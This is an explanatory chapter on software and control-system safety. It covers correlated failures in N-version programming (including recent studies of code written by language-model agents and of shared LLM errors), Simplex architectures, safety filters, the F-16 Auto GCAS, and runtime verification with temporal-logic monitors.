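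When three programs vote, writing them with different methods can make the vote fail more often, even if every method is equally good. For example, three rare kinds of landing might each make up 1 per cent of all landings. Programs written with method A fail on the first and second kinds, those written with B on the second and third, and those written with C on the first and third. Each program fails on 2 per cent of landings, but each rare kind makes two of the three programs fail, so the vote fails on 3 per cent. If all three programs were written with method A, the vote would fail on only 2 per cent.

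Airbus used differently written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping software teams apart would also have limited their conversations with system engineers, which help catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

Identical programs can also fail at different times if their inputs or internal states differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software with slightly different timing. The computers tolerated 82 per cent of software failures, because many occurred only in particular states that the two copies did not reach together. In another experiment, researchers gave the Knight–Leveson programs a slightly altered input after a failure. The programs failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending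 on the fault, so small changes help with some faults and do almost nothing for others.

### Language-model agents repeat the experiment

Paying several teams to write the same program was always expensive, but language-model agents can now write many versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus therefore repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and five agent systems running 23 language models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests and were then tested on a million more.

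| | Students | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per group of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |

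The agents wrote better programs than the students but gained much less from voting. Groups of three agent-written programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student-written programs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, but it suggests that better programs do not guarantee a better group.

The last two rows are misleading because one program makes the agents' failures look closer to independent than the students'. The agents had 3.7 times as many shared failures as expected, and the students had about ten times as many. But about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected for the agents come from possible overlap between the worst program, which failed 10,469 times, and the others. The comparison within each language is clearer. If failures were independent, we would expect 24 shared failures for Python, five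 for Rust and three for Pascal, but Ron and colleagues counted 419 for each.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one may enclose them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

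Using different languages or agent systems did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, 121 contained two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. In 81 of those 121 pairs, the programs were written in different languages, and in 87 they came from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues see their results as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. They tried every possible group of three programs and found that 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. But 10,296 of those groups had a guaranteed correct majority, because they included at least two of the 27 programs that never failed on their own. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 1,548, or 22 per cent, never failed. The groups that did fail had an average of about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Voting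 usually either removed every failure or left nearly all the failures caused by the shared mistake.

Much of the fall in average failures from 387 to 131 is also due to the single worst program, without which the remaining 47 average 173 failures each. Voting was very effective against that program because few others shared its mistakes. This protection is useful in practice because a designer would find it hard to tell in advance which programs were flawless. A program that fails on 10,469 inputs in a million has a 12 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, and one that fails on 419 has a 92 per cent chance. A program picked at random has a 56 per cent chance of being flawless, while a random group of three has a 68 per cent chance of never failing.

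Comparing the programs before the machine goes into service may be more useful. On 10,000 random inputs, a program with the circle mistake would probably fail about four times, each time disagreeing with the 27 flawless programs. An engineer could investigate the disagreement and correct the mistake, whereas a voter would pass on the wrong answer whenever most of its programs had the mistake. Such comparisons cannot reveal a mistake that every program shares.

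The circle mistake comes from one small program, but a larger study found a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems in five programming languages. They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30 per cent. Using different models made much more difference than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

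### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from over 350 models. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

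Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made each model and how it was designed. One possible reason is that good models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option. Another is that some answer keys contain mistakes, so several models may be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Those mistakes would make shared errors seem more common than they are.

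When models share mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. Users have to test the models on questions with known answers to find the best one, so voting may still help someone who does not know which model to trust.

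Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of independent opinions. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their answers, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.52 between five models that classified software packages, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent models. This is probably too low, because the calculation counts all agreement between models, including agreement on right answers. Five accurate models would agree often even if their mistakes were unrelated.

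*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At the average of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5. However, the human figures come from earlier research on different questions.

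Choosing models for their differences can recover some of the benefit. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended requests. They used a file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

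(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and together compress to 1,800, their distance is 0.8. Answers that share more patterns have a lower distance. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came only from the answers' lengths and character frequencies.

Tieman and Markou tested whether how differently two models write predicts how many mistakes they share, using ten sets of unrelated questions. Because nearly all models tend to give certain wrong answers, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much each pair would agree, then measured the agreement beyond that. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes on all ten sets, but the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong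 answers than equally capable groups. The study did not test models that use tools or work together as agents.

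## How can a simple checker make a complex controller safe?

Separately written programs tend to share mistakes, and a voter cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. One-way monitoring avoids the need for several equally capable programs. A machine can run one complex program, check what it does, and switch to a much simpler program when the complex one fails the check. Engineers then have to trust only the check, the switch and the simple program.

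### Sorting with an untrusted program

Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting task. Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, supposes that engineers have proved a slow method called Bubble Sort correct but cannot do the same for a faster, more complicated program. The machine can still use the fast program, with three safeguards:

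- The fast program can move items only through a small verified component, which does not let it add, delete or change any.
- The component goes through the finished list once and checks that the items are in order.
- A timer stops the fast program if it takes longer than its designers promised.

If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

Checking 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them with Bubble Sort can take 499,500. Without the first safeguard, a program could pass the check by replacing every item with zero. With all three in place, the machine always produces a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting in place of the fast program. At worst, the machine takes as long as Bubble Sort plus the time spent on the failed first attempt.

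Hospitals face a similar problem with pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can guarantee how a patient will use the button, so the pump has to be safe however they use it.

### Simplicity on a fixed budget

In an article of 2001, Sha compared this approach with voting when both have the same budget. As Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the article, Sha assumed that complexity causes bugs, that the last few bugs take the most effort to find, and that nobody has unlimited effort to spend. A simple formula that fits these assumptions is

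R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort its developers put into it, and k is a constant. The formula illustrates a trade-off, and Foo's slides include no measurements to support it.

Suppose a team that puts all its effort into one version achieves reliability R. Splitting the effort equally among three versions triples the exponent and lowers each version's reliability to R³. If the versions fail independently, the majority works with probability 3R⁶ − 2R⁹. When R is 90 per cent, each version is only 72.9 per cent reliable, and the vote raises this to 81.9 per cent, which is still less than the 90 per cent the team would have achieved with one version.

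By the formula, majority voting is better than a single version once each version's reliability, R, is above about 95.6 per cent, although Foo's slides conclude that a single version is nearly always better. When R is 99 per cent, the majority fails 0.26 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the single version. This advantage depends on the versions failing independently. If the three versions shared a third of their failures, the majority would fail about 1.1 per cent of the time.

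A simple backup uses the budget better. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, uses the example of a component that runs for ten years on average before failing. The formula gives these results for one year, with the same total effort in each case:

| How the team spends its effort | Probability of lasting a year |
|---|---|
| One full version | 90.5% |
| Three full versions that vote | 83.3% |
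| 90% on a full version and 10% on a backup that is a tenth as complex | 99.0% |

A backup with a tenth of the complexity, built with a tenth of the effort, is as reliable as the full version in the first row. The last figure assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the check detects every failure of the main one. If the check misses 10 per cent of those failures, the figure falls to 98.0 per cent. The backup also does less than the main program, so "lasting a year" means only that the machine stays safe. The course slides compare this to power steering, where a mechanical linkage lets the driver keep steering, with more effort, if the power fails.

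### When to switch controllers

A monitor can check whether a list is in order, but it often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is to test something easier, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. This is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which has three main parts:

- The advanced controller normally steers the machine. It may be a neural network or other software that nobody has verified.
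- The baseline controller is simple. Engineers have proved that it can keep the machine safe from a certain set of states, called the recovery region.
- The decision module checks at each time step whether the machine will stay in the recovery region. If it might not, the module gives control to the baseline controller.

Suppose the delivery drone is flying towards a wall at its top speed of 12 metres per second. Its baseline controller brakes at 3 metres per second squared and then hovers. The decision module makes a check every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take effect 0.4 seconds after it orders a switch. The advanced controller can keep control until the next check only if

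d ≥ v(T + τ) + v²/2a

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, T the time between checks, τ the delay before braking and a the deceleration. The drone would travel 1.2 metres before the next check, 4.8 metres during the delay and 24 metres while braking, so it needs at least 30 metres.

At a check 31.0 metres from the wall, the advanced controller stays in charge. At the next check the distance is 29.8 metres, so the baseline controller takes over and stops the drone one metre from the wall. If the module waited for one more check, the distance would be 28.6 metres and the drone would hit the wall at 1.1 metres per second. If the module allowed for the 24-metre braking distance but not the delay, the drone would hit the wall at 5.4 metres per second.

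The required distance is much shorter at lower speeds. At 6 metres per second it is 9 metres. But a drone below its top speed can still accelerate, so the module has to allow for the worst command the advanced controller could give. If the drone can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the half-second before braking, it needs 11.4 metres.

For machines with many interacting variables, engineers often describe the recovery region with a Lyapunov function, which behaves somewhat like energy. For a simple linear system it can take the form

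V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is a list of numbers describing how far the machine is from its target state, and P is a table of weights. If V always falls while the baseline controller is in charge, a machine that starts with V below some limit c will stay below it. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Engineers look for the largest one that fits inside the machine's physical and safety limits, and the decision module switches before the state leaves it.

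Sha's group demonstrated this with Telelab, a laboratory where people could upload control software over the web to balance a pendulum upright. When a program contained a bug, Telelab could take back control before the pendulum fell.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the flight-control software, but Sha describes two sets of control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's inputs and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. The normal set was new and complex. The secondary set came from the Boeing 747, where it had been in use for over 25 years. Sha's principle is that the normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one can stabilise it.

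The baseline controller is of little use if a fault in the advanced one can disable it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, therefore separated the two on a single chip. A neural network ran under Linux, while the sensors, motors, safety monitor and baseline controller ran in a protected area with its own memory and processor time. This addresses the danger of shared memory in autopilots such as PX4. It also lets the monitor switch controllers if the neural network's output arrives too late. In tests on a pendulum and a small rover, switching to the baseline controller prevented failures caused by the neural network. Nesti and colleagues warn that repeated switching can itself make a machine unstable, so the rule for returning control to the neural network also needs careful design.

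### Checking a plan while the machine runs

Proving a baseline controller safe in advance can be very hard, especially when a machine's motion does not follow linear equations. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof by checking the baseline controller's plans as the machine runs. At each time step:

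1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands to make a complete plan, which ends in a state that the machine can safely maintain.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the machine would stay safe throughout, the module stores this plan in place of the previous one. Otherwise it keeps the previous plan.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

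In the wall example, the plan made at 31.0 metres is to fly on for one step, brake and hover. This needs only 30 metres, so the module stores the plan. At 29.8 metres, a plan to fly on for another step would take the drone 0.2 metres too far. The module rejects it, and the drone follows the rest of the stored plan, stopping a metre from the wall. The result is the same as before, but nobody had to prove that the baseline controller works in every state.

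The safety proof is short. The machine starts with a safe plan, and at every step the module either continues with that plan or replaces it with another safe one. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce nonsense. If a simulation takes too long, the module abandons it and uses the stored plan, so a slow computer makes the machine more cautious but not unsafe.

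A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but the machine would do no useful work. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove when the advanced controller keeps full control. Its commands must always leave a way to recover, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. In practice, designers can only approximate the last two conditions, so the module will sometimes overrule a safe command.

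Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated groups of F-16 fighters controlled by neural networks. In one test, where the aircraft had to cross a circle, the networks alone caused a collision. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed in a roundabout-like pattern, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

The guarantee still depends on the model used in the simulation. If the model assumes the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared but a tailwind reduces this to 2.5, a stop that takes 30 metres in the simulation takes 34.8 in reality. A sound check has to consider every disturbance the designers expect, which takes more computing than simulating a single path.

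### Correcting single commands

A Simplex switch replaces the advanced controller altogether for a time. A safety filter instead leaves it in charge and changes only unsafe commands, usually by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive or zero when the machine is safe. The filter limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If h is the drone's distance d from the wall and the controller commands a speed v directly, the rule becomes v ≤ αd. With α at 0.25 per second, the drone may fly at 12 metres per second when 48 metres away, but at only 5 when 20 metres away. If the planner requests 8 metres per second at 20 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 5 metres per second.

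If we ignore delays, the drone never has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, the same limit as before. But this filter starts slowing the drone at 48 metres, while the Simplex switch did not intervene until 30 metres. A more complex barrier function could account for braking distance and intervene later.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of safety filters that correct a controller's commands. Near the boundary of the safe region, small changes in the machine's state can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. Two safety rules may also conflict and leave no acceptable command, for example when a drone must slow down for a wall but speed up to avoid another drone behind it. For complicated machines, the filter may not have enough time to find the smallest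 safe correction.

Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the baseline more weight as danger increases. This makes the transition smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average may take the drone straight into it. Minsky's principle of non-compromise avoids this mistake by not averaging conflicting answers.

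Shields apply a similar idea to machines that choose among a limited number of actions. For each state, designers calculate which actions leave the machine able to stay safe, and the shield blocks or replaces the rest. Suppose the drone is four minutes from its depot with six minutes of battery left. A shield would let it fly one minute farther away, because it would then have five minutes of battery for a five-minute return. The shield would block another minute, which would leave four minutes of battery for a six-minute return. By looking ahead, the shield catches a danger that a check of the current battery level would miss.

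For machines that use large general-purpose AI models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a runtime layer with a monitor, a verified controller, and either shields or a Simplex switch. In this design, the AI models help interpret scenes and make plans but do not control the machine directly.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

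The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters for over a decade, with the pilot as the advanced controller. According to Air Force Magazine, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying into the ground, often after the pilot lost consciousness or their sense of direction. Engineers had already added six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings did not help unconscious pilots, and other pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early.

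The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously calculates the path that the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the ground. Skoog's *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* explains that the computer divides the area ahead into bands by distance and uses the highest point in each to form a terrain profile. When the predicted path touches this profile, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

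Its designers set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that endangers pilots or gets in their way would probably be switched off. Pilots can also override it.

The designers kept false alarms low by measuring danger in time instead of height, because a height that is safe in a shallow descent may be far too low in a steep dive. Air Force Magazine reports that pilots in test dives did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. Auto GCAS waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, by which point a pilot who is in control will normally have pulled up.

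The system can intervene this late because its recovery manoeuvre is strong. At a steady 200 metres per second, an aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive loses about 130 metres of height at 5 g, but about 510 metres at 2 g. A system limited to 2 g would have to act much earlier, so it would interrupt more low-level flying.

Auto GCAS had made 103 flights by the end of research testing in 2010, totalling more than 141 flight hours according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). An engineer on the last flight recalled seeing dust rise from the desert floor without any unwanted activations. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the test dives were typical of real emergencies, this gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail. Developers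 later changed the path predictions and height margins to extend protection and further reduce unwanted activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in September 2014. The first credited save came that November, when a pilot dived too low during a practice ground attack, and the second followed within two months. In the fourth, on 5 May 2016, a student lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the student woke to an instructor's calls to recover and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started to roll the aircraft upright.

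The official count then rose to seven aircraft and eight people by 2018, according to a thesis by Gahan. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* puts it at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. That already exceeded the 10 lives the Air Force had predicted the system would save over the F-16's remaining years of service. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s and quoted a Lockheed Martin executive's figures of at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals but is undated, so they may be out of date.

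These cases are good evidence that Auto GCAS prevents crashes, but they do not show how much it reduces the accident rate. Measuring this would require the number of flying hours with and without the system, and the number of crashes it failed to prevent. Missing data on flying hours also once delayed the programme. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and doctor who reviewed it in 2003, found that an earlier accident study had left out flying hours. After he added them, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force laboratory that helped to develop the system, states that it can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground crashes of this kind, but does not explain the figure.

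Small civil aircraft could use a version of Auto GCAS that works through their existing autopilots. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 test flights totalling 61.3 hours, with few unwanted activations. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed serious deficiencies in its software. Civil autopilots usually pull less than 2 g, but having several escape routes to choose from can partly make up for these gentler manoeuvres.

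NASA designed the test software with ASTM F3269 in mind, a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. Runtime assurance means monitoring a complex function during flight and intervening to keep it within safe limits. LeClair and colleagues distinguish between an unwanted activation that only interrupts a flight and one that creates a new risk of collision. Regulators would treat the second kind much more strictly, because a system meant to prevent accidents would then be causing them.

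### Limits of the fallback

A Simplex design needs a safe fallback, and some machines do not have an obvious one. An aeroplane, for example, cannot pull over and stop as a car can. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aeroplanes could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes, but this works only until they run out of fuel. The drone has the same problem when it hovers, so a plan for permanent safety must include a place to land and enough battery to reach it.

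Less agile aircraft may be unable to climb over the terrain ahead even when they could turn away from it. In 2019, Gahan therefore tested a system for these aircraft that could choose among several escape paths. American military bombers and transport aircraft had no automatic ground collision avoidance at the time. The monitor has to act while escape is still possible, because changing controllers after that will not help.

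Designers can also define the recovery region too cautiously. Suppose the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared in calm air but at only 2 in a strong tailwind. A decision module that always allows for the tailwind reserves 42 metres for the drone to stop from 12 metres per second. In calm air it takes control 12 metres earlier than necessary, which could keep the drone out of narrow streets where it could fly safely.

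Jäger and colleagues address this by calculating recovery regions for different conditions in advance and selecting the right one as the machine runs. Their decision module can also choose among several baseline controllers, since one may recover from states that another cannot. They tested the design in simulations and on a wheeled robot whose advanced controller had learned by imitation, and it kept the robot safe when they introduced faults. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than 10 per cent of the time between commands. Switching between precalculated regions makes the machine less cautious without much extra computing during operation, but the module now also depends on identifying the current conditions correctly. If it uses the recovery region for calm air during a strong tailwind, it will switch to the baseline controller too late.

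Every decision module depends on its sensors in a similar way. If the drone's distance sensor reads two metres too high, the module may leave the advanced controller in charge until the wall is only 28 metres away. The drone then needs 28.8 metres to stop, so it crashes even though the module worked as designed. Engineers can add the largest expected sensor error to the required distance, making it 32 metres here, but this restricts the advanced controller more on every flight.

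Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its stored map. It checks its data before it acts, but it cannot avoid a new tower missing from the map. It was also designed only to avoid the ground, so its pull-up could take the aircraft into the path of another one. Developers have built a combined system that also accounts for nearby aircraft, although Wetsig reports that it still lacked a suitable data link.

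### Letting the learned part help the trusted part

Self-driving cars make the sensor problem harder, because they usually rely on machine learning to find obstacles in the first place. An earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a simpler obstacle detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its designers proved that, under stated conditions, it detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

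y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the guarantee at 30 metres would cover obstacles at least half a metre high. If the learned system misses an obstacle that this detector finds, the safety layer stops the car. The weakness is that a full stop is its only response, even when the car could simply steer around the obstacle.

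In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, let the two layers exchange information to avoid some of these stops. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limits the action would break and requests another. It also checks the new proposal, and if that fails too, it uses its own safe action. In the drone example, the safety layer might send the wall's position and receive a route around it, instead of braking at once.

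This exchange keeps the one-way guarantee because the learned layer never approves its own actions. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe under three assumptions: the check never passes an unsafe action, the safety layer always has a safe action available, and the vehicle stays within the conditions for which engineers designed that layer. The proof treats the vehicle's state as fixed during the exchange, but a real vehicle keeps moving, so the request for a second proposal needs a deadline. If the drone were flying at 12 metres per second and waited half a second for a new route, it would travel six metres, and the decision module would have to add that to the required distance.

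Information also flows from the learned layer to the safety layer, and this changes the guarantee more than the reverse flow does. For example, the safety layer can use the learned layer's estimate of where the lanes are to judge whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Safety standards normally forbid using unverified information this way, because a mistake by the learned layer could then affect the layer that is supposed to catch it.

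Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which the safety layer can use output from the rest of the car's software without losing the guarantee of Perception Simplex. They represent the software as a network of functions, with arrows showing where a fault in one can affect another. In their main example, lane detection and obstacle detection are on separate branches, so a mistake in the learned obstacle detector cannot spread through the software to the lane estimate that the safety layer uses. The lane estimate can still be wrong, but such errors could already cause planning errors in the original design, and Perception Simplex guaranteed protection only against missed obstacles.

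The learned layer and the safety layer send each other information, but only the safety layer checks the other. The design gives up some of the safety layer's independence. Lane and obstacle detection may use the same sensors, so mud on a camera could cause mistakes in both even though no arrow connects them. If a wrong lane estimate then led the safety layer to treat an obstacle as outside the car's path, the car might not stop even if lidar detected the obstacle.

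## How is a monitor built from a written requirement?

A decision module needs only the current distance and speed to decide whether the drone can still stop before a wall. Many other requirements concern the order and timing of events, such as "after a low-battery warning, begin landing within ten seconds". A monitor for this requirement has to record when a warning occurred. In runtime verification, a field that grew partly out of NASA's work on the Remote Agent, engineers write such requirements in a formal language, and software generates the monitors from them.

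### From a sentence to a state machine

Many tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". If w stands for a low-battery warning and l for the start of a landing, the formula

G(w → F l)

means that every warning is eventually followed by a landing. It sets no deadline, so engineers add one:

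G(w → F≤10 l)

Here F≤10 means "now or within ten seconds". If the monitor reads the drone's state once a second, this is shorthand for "now, or at the next step, or at the step after that", and so on up to ten steps.

Software can turn the formula into a machine with twelve states:

- Clear. No warning is waiting for a landing.
- Waiting 0 to Waiting 9. The number is the seconds since the oldest unanswered warning.
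- Violated. The drone has missed a deadline.

The monitor starts in Clear, and a warning moves it to Waiting 0. Each further second without a landing adds one to the count, and a landing returns the monitor to Clear. Another second without a landing in Waiting 9 moves it to Violated, where it stays. The monitor does not need to time later warnings separately, because the oldest warning has the earliest deadline and a single landing satisfies the requirement for every pending warning.

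Suppose the drone responds to one warning, the operator cancels the landing at second 12, and another warning comes at second 20:

| Second | Event | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Clear | Not yet known |
| 3 | Warning | Waiting 0 | Not yet known |
| 8 | None | Waiting 5 | Not yet known |
| 9 | Landing begins | Clear | Not yet known |
| 20 | Warning | Waiting 0 | Not yet known |
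| 29 | None | Waiting 9 | Not yet known |
| 30 | None | Violated | False |
| 31 | Landing begins | Violated | False |

Some formulas need far larger machines. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the size of an LTL monitor can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula. If that meant 2^(2ⁿ) states for a formula of length n, a formula of length five could have a monitor with more than four billion states. The monitor for the battery requirement would need only 102 states, even if it read the drone's state ten times a second, and a programmer could replace most of them with a counter.

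### Why monitors need a third verdict

In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor outputs "true" if the requirement will hold however the trace continues, "false" if it will fail however the trace continues, and "?", meaning not yet known, in all other cases. A verdict of true or false is therefore permanent. To build such a monitor, software makes one machine that recognises when the requirement is certain to hold and another that recognises when it is certain to fail, then runs them side by side.

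If "true" and "false" were the only verdicts, the monitor would sometimes have to give one before the outcome was known. At second 8 in the example, the drone still has five seconds to begin landing, so either verdict could turn out to be wrong.

The battery monitor can never output "true" during a flight, because there could always be another warning. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes later versions of LTL that split the inconclusive verdict into two more informative ones. For the battery monitor, one could mean that the drone has responded to every warning so far, and the other could mean that a warning is still unanswered. When a flight ends, this distinction helps engineers decide whether the drone broke the requirement, for example if it lost power four seconds after a warning.

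Without the ten-second deadline, the monitor could never reach a verdict. However long the drone stayed in the air after a warning, it might still land later, so the monitor could never report a violation. It also could never confirm that the requirement was met, because the drone might fail to land after a future warning. Researchers call a requirement monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict.

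| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone always stays inside the fence | G p | No | Yes |
| The drone eventually reaches the depot | F p | Yes | No |
| The drone stays low until it receives clearance | p U r | Yes | Yes |
| The drone keeps regaining its satellite signal forever | G F p | No | No |
| Every warning is eventually followed by a landing | G(w → F l) | No | No |

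All but the last two requirements are monitorable, although this does not guarantee a verdict. If the drone never reaches the depot, the monitor for F p outputs "not yet known" forever.

A requirement can also become impossible to decide partway through a trace. The requirement "the drone has a satellite signal at the next step, or keeps regaining one forever" holds if the signal is there at the next step. Otherwise it depends on whether the drone keeps regaining a signal forever, which no finite trace can confirm or refute. Bollig notes that researchers call such a trace "ugly", while a good trace confirms the requirement and a bad one refutes it.

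This is a common problem. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites an earlier count in which 43 of 97 formulas based on common software requirements could never get a definite verdict. Fischer's monitor instead makes a prediction with a level of confidence. The method assumes that the machine moves between a finite number of states with fixed but unknown probabilities, none smaller than some known minimum. The monitor finds the system of this kind that was most likely to produce the trace so far, and predicts whether that system would meet the requirement. It then compares this explanation with the best one that would give the opposite answer.

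Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent, and the drone now cycles through a set of states and has left each one 500 times. If one of those states had another exit, the chance that the drone never took it would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Fischer proves that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without limit. A real drone fits the assumptions less well, because the probabilities change as its battery ages and the weather varies.

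### How monitoring differs from testing and proof

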